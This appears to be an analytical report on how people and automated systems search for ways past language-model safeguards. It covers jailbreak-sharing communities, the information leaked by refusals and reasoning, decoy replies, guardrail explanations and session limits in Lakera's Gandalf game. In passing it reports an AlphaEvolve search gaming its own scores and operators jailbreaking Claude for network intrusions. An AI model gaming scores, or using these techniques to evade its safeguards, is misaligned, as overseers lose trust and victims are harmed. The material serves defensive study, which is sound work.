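A real attacker can combine human effort with automated attacks, even though contests pit the two against each other. In interactive evolution, users tired after a few hundred judgements, so designers gave part of the work to the computer or, as in Picbreeder, divided it among many people. A person looking for a way past a safeguard can do both.

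### Choosing from an AI's suggestions

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it helps when a machine writes candidate questions. Crowdworkers read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked the answer to each in the text. They earned a bonus for every valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. Some workers wrote all their questions unaided, while others could request questions from a second model and accept, edit or ignore them. Three other workers checked each question, so nonsense didn't count as fooling the model.

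The program first suggested either the questions to which the second model assigned the highest probability or those that the target had answered worst when the program tried them on it. In some versions it also suggested which words in the passage to ask about. The table gives results for a second model trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier systems.

| Help | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the target | Minutes per fooling question |
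|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 |
| Questions, most probable first | 54.2 | 3.1% | 41 |
| Questions, target's worst first | 63.9 | 6.3% | 21 |
| Answers and questions, most probable first | 38.5 | 5.6% | 16 |
| Answers and questions, target's worst first | 44.2 | 9.5% | 11 |

The most effective arrangement raised the fooling rate about fivefold and cut the time per success by 86%. Most of the speed gain came from the suggested answers. Workers given only suggested questions were slower than unaided workers in six of nine arrangements, probably because a difficult question takes time to read and repair. People who edited candidates in the colour-matching experiment made a similar trade-off.

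Screening the suggestions may have mattered more than the workers' effort to win. In a separate test, Bartolo and colleagues didn't ask workers to fool the target, and only 0.6% of the workers' unaided questions fooled it. When the program offered questions it had already tried on the target, the rate rose to 4.0%, more than double the rate for unaided workers competing for the bonus.

A chat user would find that kind of screening harder because, unless they have a copy of the target, each candidate they screen is another request that the developer can see. The target in this experiment also lacked safeguards, and getting a factual question wrong is a much more ordinary failure than giving a forbidden answer. The size of the gain may not carry over, although workers achieved it while asking the tool for fewer than one suggestion per question on average.

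### What the person still contributes

More recent systems write and score thousands of candidates without anyone choosing between them. In one of these, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program and an automatic check scores each version. It works much like the evolutionary attack by Nasr and colleagues, but on permitted problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for more than 2,300 experiments over three months.

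The mathematicians supplied a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the scoring function. They often had to restate the goal after seeing the search's results. Experienced users had found, for example, that asking for a program to search for the best arrangement of touching spheres within a time limit worked better than asking for the arrangement directly.

Scores needed similar attention. One participant wanted to slice every edge in a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The search stalled because every solution with six cuts got the same score, however close it was to needing only five. The participant and the developers discussed giving partial credit for near misses, with a heavy penalty for each unsliced edge. But the participant warned that a solution covering 99% of the edges might look very different from one that covered them all. An attacker who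 rewards partial answers takes the same risk, because the reply that comes closest may not lead to a complete answer.

The system also raised its score without solving the problem. In one case it redefined what the length of a list meant. An AI critic with information about common tricks caught some of these before an experiment began, but others appeared only during the run. One mathematician said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." Participants usually noticed this by looking at pictures of the results, since the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. They then had to close the loophole and start again.

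This kind of help reduces the number of candidates a person judges, but it creates other work. Participants had trouble telling apart the dozens of slightly different experiments they accumulated. They were experts with generous computing resources, and the study was observational, so it doesn't measure how much of their success depended on steering.

### Letting an AI do the scoring

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, replaced that score with a language model's judgement, and they describe the result as an automated form of interactive evolutionary computation. One model splits a vague request into requirements that have a yes or no answer. "Make a good chart" might become a question about whether the chart has a title and another about whether it is a scatter plot. The judging model checks each requirement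 and explains what is missing, and a third model uses the comments to revise the candidate:

**fitness = requirements met ÷ total requirements**

Zhao and colleagues tested an evolutionary method on complicated instructions, and the share of replies that met every requirement rose from 72% to 95%. The 72% came from single replies by a small model, while the evolutionary version kept four candidates, ran for three rounds and received comments from a stronger model. The test showed that the whole arrangement works on permitted tasks, but some of the gain must come from the extra attempts and the stronger model's advice.

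Splitting a goal into parts gives the searcher partial successes to build on, like the shoe-shop customer's, unless every reply is the same refusal.

An AI judge doesn't tire, but its preferences can mislead the search. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares ratings of answers to 150 questions with ratings of sad, cheerful, angry and fearful versions of the same answers. Changing the tone changed the ratings, by amounts that varied between judges. The judges were rating quality, so the results don't show that they would misclassify jailbreaks. But a search that kept the highest-rated replies for many rounds could end up selecting for tone.

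Researchers check such judges against human labels, which are also imperfect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.823 among the people who labelled one of its two test sets, where 1 is perfect agreement, so some of a judge's apparent errors may be cases on which people disagree. Each test set also came from a team that had proposed one of the judges being compared, which could favour that judge. An attacker who cares whether an answer is correct still has reason to read some of the results.

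### Directing an attack from outside

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented criminal example of this division of labour. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its Claude model to break into computer networks. It attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a handful. The operators first had to get Claude past its own safeguards, and then used it as a tool to search the victims' networks.

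Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to intrusion, and decided which data to take. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six such decision points per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could in principle supervise 25 such tasks at once, which would largely remove fatigue as a limit on the search.

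The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It inferred Claude's share of the work mainly from the pace and volume of requests. It could see only what happened on Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere.

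In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described human-AI collaboration as the main way of working in cyber operations, with people setting the strategy, splitting the work into manageable parts and stepping in when the AI made errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker in the company's cyber investigations, including lone individuals.

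One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, automated all four steps of an adaptive attack. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's tools, and revised the tools until no product did. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the process. Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common such automation is.

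### Communities that share what works

Attackers without an automated system can still get help from each other, and many people try jailbreaking at least once. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about a quarter of the chatbot users surveyed had tried it (168 men and 60 women). Many were curious, wanted entertainment or wanted information the chatbot had refused to give.

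The most detailed study of the jailbreaks people share covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They traced the prompts to 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one prompt. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and began targeting newer models as they appeared.

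Shen and colleagues then sorted prompts with similar wording into 131 families, which they call "communities" although they are groups of texts, not people. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger family over 208 days.

The researchers suggest that people copy effective prompts more, so those prompts last longer. But a family could also have more versions because it circulated for longer. These lifetimes also measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. Some prompts lasted in both senses. Five of those tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

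Prompts collected in 2025 and tested on newer systems did much worse. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found 198 distinct prompts in online communities between January and May of that year and tested 71 rewrites of each on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of the tests produced a jailbreak, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Success on one model was a limited predictor of success on another.

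The contrast with 2023 probably reflects better safeguards, but the two studies also chose their prompts differently. Shen and colleagues took most of theirs from the largest families, while the 2.0% includes many rewrites that may have spoiled a working prompt. That 2.0% is still about 2,500 successful combinations, and a member of a community needs only one of them, provided someone has labelled it as working.

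Gasmi and colleagues took a single snapshot, so they couldn't update the lifetimes. *Blind Compliance* (2026) notes that jailbreaks circulate widely within these communities but get little study outside them.

### The first success among many searchers

Suppose 500 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a new safeguard, and their results are independent. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. The expected number of successes is five.

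If five of 500 people succeed and keep quiet, the other 495 are no better off. But if one of the five posts a technique that works for half of the people who copy it, about 250 of the 500 could succeed the next day. The average success rate before the post would not have predicted this. The important quantities for a developer are how soon the first person succeeds, how easily others can copy the technique, and how quickly the developer can block it.

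The 99.3% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but people who read the same forums are likely to try similar things. In the simplest case, the 500 people divide equally between a few approaches. Each approach has a 1% chance of working, and it works either for everyone who tries it or for no one.

| Different approaches among 500 people | Chance that at least one person succeeds |
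|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 1 | 1% |

The average success rate is 1% in every row, so the expected number of successes is always five. But when attempts are more similar, a breach is less likely, and many more people succeed if one occurs. If all 500 people use the same approach, there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that everyone does.

Real attempts usually fall between identical and independent. In a common statistical model (the beta-binomial), everyone's chance of success rises and falls together. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's results, the chance of at least one success drops to about 83%, and with a correlation of 0.05, to about 47%.

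People's attempts can also be correlated because they all face the same safeguard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new filter has a flaw. If it does, each person has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and if it doesn't, nobody can get through. Each person's overall chance of success is still 1%. But even with a million people, the chance that someone succeeds can't exceed 10%, because nobody can succeed unless the flaw exists.

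*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured, on a small scale, how much variety helps an attacker. It gave an automated attacker three alternative sets of instructions and let it refine each attack for three rounds. The best set succeeded on 69% of harmful requests against one small model and 75% against another, while the three together succeeded on 88% and 93%. Using all three also tripled the number of attempts, which must account for some of the gain.

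Ordinary users probably try a wide variety of tactics. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes an earlier project, WildTeaming, that mined real conversations with chatbots and found about 5,700 distinct clusters of jailbreak tactics. If many of those tactics fail for different reasons, a large population of users is closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

### What copying gains and loses

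Copying speeds up a search because people can start from the best result anyone has found. If 500 people each produce one result, the best will average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight replies that one person reads. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of the gain per round as 1.5 standard deviations for the group and 0.7 for the individual.

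The group improves only about twice as fast per round as one person would, because each additional person adds less to the best result. Its larger advantage is that it can keep searching for longer, since each member does a small part of the work and another can continue from the same prompt when one loses interest. This assumes that members can tell which result is best, which is difficult when many posts exaggerate. Shen and colleagues found that commenters often discussed whether shared jailbreaks worked.

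JailbreakChat, a website that ran from 2023 to 2024, let users vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and listed the most popular first. In evolutionary terms, the votes gave the community a shared measure of fitness. They also directed new users towards the same few prompts, which saved effort but left fewer people exploring alternatives.

Small revisions kept some of these prompts working. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%. The altered copies kept whatever made the originals work, so heritability was high. These results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for current ones.

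Copying also makes attacks easier to recognise. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% by the end. That decline is serious for a company handling millions of requests, but the detector still caught most attacks because the popular ones changed slowly. The researchers simulated much of the daily traffic using votes on JailbreakChat, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it.

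Some communities try to keep their techniques private. Shen and colleagues found one family of prompts that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. In the Discord comments, people had explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Keeping a technique private makes it last longer, but it also excludes people who might have improved it.

Automated systems can now draw on attack tactics that a community has made public. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes work at the bank Capital One that starts from 13,311 publicly collected tactics and about 50,500 harmful requests. Pairing each request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. A small learning system predicts which combinations are likely to succeed, a language model turns those into attacks, and a judging model scores the results.

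Over 10,000 trials, the system succeeded more than twice as often as combining tactics at random, and it found a wider range of successful requests. What it learned from one model also worked against another without retraining. The tests covered three open models, and the judge could mistake failures for successes, so the result may not carry over to the best-defended commercial systems. Most of the successful attacks were of types people had already discovered.

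## How much does each reply tell the attacker, and can it be withheld?

Every search in the previous sections, whether by hand or by software, depends on what the target returns. A flat refusal shows only that one request failed. A partial answer also shows which parts of a subject the system will discuss, and a stated reason for refusing may reveal the condition that the next request has to meet. Token probabilities are more precise still, because they can show that a change to the request made a forbidden reply slightly more likely even though that reply didn't appear. Visible reasoning can reveal which rule the model treated the request as breaking. Developers control most of these signals, but they usually can't withhold them from attackers without also withholding them from other users.

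### Measuring a reply in bits

The *mutual information* between a reply and an unknown fact is how much reading the reply reduces uncertainty about the fact, on average. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the shoe-shop customer thinks it equally likely that the assistant's rule covers only the discount code or everything about staff discounts. They ask how the discount works. The assistant answers helpfully 80% of the time under the narrow rule and 20% of the time under the broad one. A helpful answer therefore raises the customer's confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 80%, and an unhelpful one lowers it to 20%. Either reply reduces the customer's uncertainty from one bit to 0.72 bits, so it gives them 0.28 bits of information. A reply that settled the question would give them the full bit, and a refusal would give them nothing if the assistant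 always refused under both rules.

These bits measure what the searcher learns, unlike the bits of selection earlier, which measured how much more likely a result becomes.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to estimate how many queries an attack needs. They claim that an attacker who tolerates an error probability of ε needs at least this many:

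**log2(1/ε) ÷ I**

Here I is the most information one reply can give about the target, such as whether an attack works. If the formula is right, halving I doubles the attacker's work.

The experiments covered GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract a hidden system prompt, get a harmful reply, or recover text that unlearning was meant to remove, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Some attacks only paraphrased a prepared instruction until it worked. Others adapted to the target's responses, using either Greedy Coordinate Gradient or PAIR, a program in which one language model rewrites requests based on another's replies.

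Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen.

If the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks, a log-log plot of the two should show a straight line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the average slope for each of the seven models was between −0.97 and −1.03. For paraphrasing attacks, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. The paraphrasing attacks didn't use the extra information, so it makes sense that a larger leak didn't speed them up as it did the adaptive attacks.

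### Where the proof falls short

The proof of the formula relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the error in a guess to the information behind it. For a yes-or-no target with equally likely answers, the inequality gives a weaker minimum:

**(1 − h(ε)) ÷ I**

The binary entropy h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. It approaches zero as ε shrinks, so this minimum levels off at 1/I instead of growing with log(1/ε). For example, if a reply always reveals whether the answer is yes or no, I is one bit and one query is enough. For an error of one in a thousand, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula would give about ten queries.

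Growth with log(1/ε) does occur when replies are noisy, but showing this takes a separate argument, based on sequential testing. In a sequential test, the attacker adds up the evidence from each reply and stops once the total favours one answer strongly enough. If the shoe-shop customer could ask repeatedly in fresh sessions, they would stop once either helpful or unhelpful replies were ahead by a set margin. A margin of four keeps the error below 1%.

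| Tolerated error | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Average replies in a sequential test | Kaneko and Baldwin's claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 8.3 | 35.8 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 11.7 | 47.8 |

The formula correctly predicts that the sequential test needs more replies as the tolerated error falls, but the number stays well below the claimed minimum. Even a customer who took the majority of a fixed batch of 13 replies would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Kaneko and Baldwin use a sequential test to argue that an attacker can match their minimum, but such a test's speed depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies in the two cases. In this example the divergence is 1.2 bits, over four times the mutual information. A developer therefore can't treat the formula as a guaranteed safety margin.

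When the target is a hidden string, the minimum number of replies depends mainly on how many strings are possible. If the customer still has to find six characters of the discount code, each a letter or a digit, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, or 31 bits. Fano's inequality implies that, at half a bit per reply, they need at least 60 replies to be 99% sure of the code. But a single reply that prints the code supplies all 31 bits, so the shop can rely on this minimum only if no reply can leak that much.

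The theorem also leaves out the work of finding an attack that succeeds. It gives only the number of replies needed to answer a question the attacker has already posed, such as whether a particular attack works. A customer who is certain that "give me the code" will fail still has to think of asking for a sample payment page.

Kaneko and Baldwin still found that, across three kinds of attack, software that could see more needed far fewer queries. The slopes are harder to interpret. When successes are very rare, the outcome of each attempt is nearly certain in advance, so it provides little information. Hard targets would then leak little per query and take many queries to break even if the theorem were false. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrasing attacks did not follow the same pattern. Also, a jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the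 reply as harmful, but a flagged reply may not be useful to an attacker.

A person would probably gain less than software from token probabilities, which are tedious to read, and more from reasons stated in words.

### Refusing without explaining

The most direct way to limit what an attacker learns from each reply is to give the same short refusal every time. The drawback is clearest for AI agents, where a *guardrail*, or filter, checks each action before the agent takes it. Explaining why an action was blocked can help the agent correct its plan, but an attacker may be able to read the explanation too.

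*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks an agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. Someone has planted an instruction in a notice to send the money to a different account. If the guardrail blocks the payment with a fixed message, the agent gives up without adjusting the rent. If the message explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. A safer message points out that the tenant's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of any condition they could meet with forged evidence.

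The researchers compared these approaches using an AI attacker that read every message and had five attempts at each scenario.

| Guardrail | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, no training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Without training, explanations raised the attacker's success rate by nine percentage points but helped the honest user by only 1.5. In training, the guardrail and an attacker each revised a set of written tactics over several rounds, based on what had worked. The attacker needed to be able to read the guardrail's messages during this process. When the researchers replaced those messages with a fixed text, the trained guardrail let 39.5% of attacks through, presumably because it had no feedback on which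 messages gave too much away.

Training changed the guardrail's decisions as well as its messages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. In another test, with a stronger model as the guardrail, Man and colleagues kept the trained decision rules and changed only the message. Task completion rose from 60.1% with the fixed message to 86.1% with the trained one, while attack success was nearly the same, at 22.6% and 22.1%.

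This is good evidence that some explanations help honest users much more than attackers. It may not extend to jailbreaks, because the safer messages refer to a trusted copy of the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Developers can also hide which safeguard refused a request. An attacker who knows this may adapt, by disguising their wording if a filter blocked them or trying to persuade the model if it declined. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a filter that replaces each blocked reply with one fixed text. The system's operators can count the filter's refusals exactly because they know that text, but an outsider doesn't. In one test, the filter produced 28 of the 62 refusals and the model the other 34, so an attacker who blamed the same safeguard every time would often have been wrong. An attacker may still recognize the fixed text because it repeats word for word.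 Even identical refusals reveal that a request failed, which is useful to someone who can collect many such decisions.

### Hidden reasoning, delay and randomness

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide their models' raw reasoning, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered it from models of all three companies (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check how a model reached its answer.

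Delayed enforcement makes it harder for users to tell what caused a penalty. If a developer restricts an account after 20 different requests, any of which could have been the reason, the user has 4.3 bits of uncertainty about which one it was. OpenAI's offline reviews of how people use Astra could have this effect. But delay conceals only the developer's decision. The attacker has already read the replies and knows whether they were useful, and may have received a harmful answer before anyone acted. An honest user who loses access a week later has just as much trouble working out why.

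Randomness in a model's replies can help either the attacker or the defender. Kaneko and Baldwin varied how randomly the models chose tokens. When the choices were less random, the replies leaked less information and the attacks took more queries. More varied replies may expose more of what a model can say.

Adding noise to a safeguard's decisions slows attackers down by making the system worse for everyone. Suppose the shoe shop made its assistant more erratic, so that it answered helpfully 60% of the time under the narrow rule and 40% under the broad one. The customer would then need about 59 replies on average, instead of 6.6, to identify the rule with less than a 1% chance of error. But the assistant would also treat customers wrongly 40% of the time instead of 20%, which no shop would accept.

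### Replies that falsely signal success

A developer can also send false feedback. If an automated attacker's judging model misclassifies a harmless reply as a successful jailbreak, the attacker may stop early or use its remaining attempts to refine a prompt that failed.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called ProAct. When the protected model refuses a request, a second model writes a decoy, and a third checks whether the decoy looks convincing and sends it back for revision if it doesn't. The researchers tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks. On one test set, ProAct cut the success rate of the strongest attack, which works over several turns, from 100% to 9% against GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The reduction was smaller for some other models. On the same requests, the rate fell from 54% to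 29% for GPT-5 mini, and from 99% to 64% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked attacks on an ordinary filter to show how refusals help attackers. They included only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the cumulative success rate had to reach 100%. It was 12% at the first step and reached 100% by the fifth. These figures show when the attacks succeeded, but they don't measure how much the refusals contributed.

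*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) explains mathematically why decoys can work. With ordinary refusals, an attacker's judge can discard every blocked reply, and the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the attacker makes more attempts. Decoys make the replies the judge accepts less trustworthy.

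Suppose a model would produce 1,000 harmful replies, and a filter catches 950 and replaces them with decoys. If the attacker's judge accepts 97% of the real replies and 71% of the decoys, it will pass on about 49 real replies and 675 decoys. An attacker who checks one of these by hand has only a 6.7% chance of finding a real one, however many requests the software sends.

The limit rises quickly if the attacker checks more replies, reaching 29% for someone who examines five accepted ones. Soosahabi and Namsani also combined six judges under a stricter rule, which accepted 8% of decoys and 82% of real successes. With that panel, the attacker's chance rises to 35% with one check by hand and 88% with five. Decoys therefore work best against fully automated attacks, since a person who carefully reads even a few replies can undo much of the benefit.

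In the experiments, three automated attacks were each run on 50 harmful goals against two models. The verified success rate was between 6% and 20% with plain refusals, depending on the attack and the model, and between 0% and 2% with decoys. One attack, GPTFuzz, stopped after about seven rounds on average instead of about 36, usually because it had counted a decoy as a success.

Soosahabi and Namsani then told the judge in PAIR to expect cooperative-looking replies with no usable content, and made the program confirm each success by repeating the request. It still succeeded on only two goals (4%), compared with five (10%) under plain refusals, a difference that could easily be luck. More strikingly, 35 of the 37 successes it reported were decoys, despite the warning in its instructions.

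*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines misleading replies with deliberate delay. The system answers suspicious requests vaguely at first and becomes more deceptive as a conversation looks more like an attack. It was tested on 100 adversarial conversations of three to ten turns, with four models that are now old. Average attack success ranged from 6% to 14% across the models, compared with 11% to 26% under the best of four other defences for each model. AI judges rated 53% to 67% of the replies as successfully misleading.

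HoneyTrap takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per interaction, which Li and colleagues present as a way to use up the attacker's resources. That delay might matter to a program that sends thousands of requests, but a person would hardly notice it. The tests also used adversarial conversations from a prepared dataset, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had looked strong against fixed attacks like these.

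### Would a person believe the decoy?

Automated judges often misclassify decoys as harmful answers. The six that Soosahabi and Namsani tested did so for between 43% and 98% of decoys. Judges based on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 gave ProAct's decoys average scores of 4.8 and 4.5 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request.

People may be better than language models at recognizing decoys, depending on what they want. Some of ProAct's decoys appear to give detailed instructions in Morse code, emoji or another encoding. A language model that scores replies on confident tone and detail may accept these, but a person who decodes the message will find nothing useful. Soosahabi and Namsani's decoys were ordinary prose, with a friendly opening, loosely related text and a follow-up question. Many readers would soon notice that they contained no usable steps.

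An attacker is hard to deceive when the goal is easy to check, such as getting a working discount code. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their analysis, which assumes that checking results is slow or expensive. Technical answers fit that assumption better, since someone with no training in the subject might well accept an answer that is fluent but wrong.

The evidence on whether decoy replies fool people is indirect. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five human raters accepted slightly fewer replies as successful jailbreaks than AI judges did, but the replies weren't decoys. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that many of its 303 participants were susceptible to deception by AI agents, but those participants had less reason for suspicion than someone attacking a system that might send decoys. Soosahabi and Namsani propose testing decoys in hacking competitions, which would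 show whether human attackers waste time on them or learn to distrust every apparent success.

### What honest users lose

A filter that sends decoys to suspected attackers will also send them to people it flags by mistake. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of 10 million legitimate requests, 10,000 requests will get a deceptive reply. People who are wrongly blocked at least know to rephrase, complain or look elsewhere. But a security engineer who gets a decoy might spend an afternoon on a fix that was never meant to work, and a nurse who asked about a dangerous dose might believe a meaningless answer. Once users know that a system sometimes deceives people, they also have less reason to trust its genuine answers.

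The published tests provide little evidence about how decoys affect legitimate users. ProAct left two models' scores on IFEval unchanged, but that benchmark measures whether a model follows instructions on matters such as length and format. Models have little reason to refuse those requests, and ProAct acts only when a model refuses. Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap maintained response quality in 100 harmless conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. A fairer test would use legitimate requests that sound dangerous, since those are the most likely to trigger a decoy.

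Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on honest users either, and they accept that a clear refusal is sometimes necessary as a warning or an explanation. They suggest choosing between refusal and misdirection based on the system's confidence that it is under attack. Using misdirection only after a run of suspicious requests would spare most people who trigger a filter once, but it would also give a real attacker several honest refusals to learn from first.

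## Does ending a session after repeated blocks work?

A developer who counts suspicious requests can simply stop answering instead of sending decoys. Ending a session after a set number of blocks is a basic *stateful defence*, which judges each request together with earlier ones. In this case, the earlier blocks are treated as evidence of an attack. The best data come from an online game, in which a limit of three blocks would have stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past every filter. In most chat products, though, a user can open a new conversation, and the limit achieves much less if the count restarts each time.

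### A game about a password

In Gandalf, a public web game from the AI security company Lakera, a language model knows a password and players try to extract it. Players who type the correct password into a separate box move to a harder level, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a special version of the game that ran for about five weeks in late 2024. It produced 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. A session was everything one player sent on one level before entering the password or giving up.

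The first level had no defence, and the second added a short instruction to protect the password. The next three came in random order. One used a word filter, one used a second model call to check each exchange, and one gave the model long, detailed instructions. The last level combined all three.

The software also randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open-ended chat, summarising text, or talking only about wizards. This kept skilled players from choosing their targets, as they can in many contests.

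### Counting sessions instead of requests

A threat model sets out who might attack a system and what they can do. In the one that Pfister and colleagues propose, attackers and ordinary users are separate populations, and the session is the unit for both. They define three measures:

- The *attacker failure rate* is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a success.
- The *session completion rate* is the share of ordinary users' sessions that the defence doesn't block.
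- *Attacks per exploit* is the average number of attacks that successful attackers sent.

The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and looks for the defence with the highest value of:

**(1 − λ) × security + λ × utility**

Security can be measured as the attacker failure rate, and utility as the session completion rate. If λ is the weight on utility, the best defence blocks everything when λ is 0, because only security matters, and blocks nothing when λ is 1, because only utility matters.

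The unit matters because an attacker can try many times. Suppose the online shoe shop installs a filter that flags 95% of attempts to get its discount code. An attacker who makes 30 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, will get the code 79% of the time, so the attacker failure rate is only 21%.

The shop could end the session after a set number of flags. The table shows the effect if the filter also flags 1% of ordinary customers' requests and 10% of requests from employees, who often ask about discounts. Customers and employees send 30 requests per session.

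| Flags that end the session | Attackers who fail | Customers who finish | Employees who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 74% | 4% |
| 2 | 90% | 96% | 18% |
| 3 | 86% | 99.7% | 41% |
| 7 | 70% | Almost 100% | 97% |
| No limit | 21% | 100% | 100% |

With equal weight on security and utility (λ = 0.5), the best limit is two flags if the users are customers and seven if they are employees, so the shop needs to know who uses the assistant before it can choose a sensible limit. The table makes the higher limits look slightly better than they are, because a session with one or two wrongly refused requests still counts as finished.

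### How players did against the filters

These are the results for GPT-4 in open-ended chat:

| Defence | Sessions in which the player failed | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 |
| Word filter | 43% | 16.4 |
| Second model call | 39% | 13.9 |
| Long instructions | 93% | 33.9 |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 |

Players failed less often against the combined defence than against the long instructions alone, even though the combination includes those instructions. This is probably because only players who had beaten all three separate defences could reach the last level, and they were better attackers than the average player. Those who succeeded still needed far more attempts.

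Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached the combined defence beat it, depending on the task. These percentages match the number of winners divided by everyone who had passed the earlier levels, which would include people who qualified for the last level and then stopped playing. Players failed in 58% to 100% of sessions on that level, depending on the task and model, so the win rate among people who actually tried it was probably higher than reported. Few players got that far, so the rates for individual models are imprecise.

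Combining filters helped because they caught different attacks. Pfister and colleagues resubmitted players' final prompts to each of the three separate defences. Blocking a prompt if any defence flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks, but let through only 62% of a set of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Blocking a prompt only if all three flagged it let through 99% of the harmless requests, but stopped only 14.5% of the attacks.

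### Replaying the sessions with a limit

To test a session limit, Pfister and colleagues took sessions in which a player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the three defences blocked. They ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences and counted the blocks. With the combined defence, a limit of three blocks would have ended 75% of the sessions before the player succeeded.

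The limit works because most people fail several times before they find an attack that gets through, but it misses those who succeed with few failures. The shoe-shop customer received two refusals in five turns, so a limit of three would not have stopped them. A limit of two would have ended the session on the fourth turn, before the request that produced the code. Two was also the best limit in the study when λ was 0.4 and the users' requests resembled attacks.

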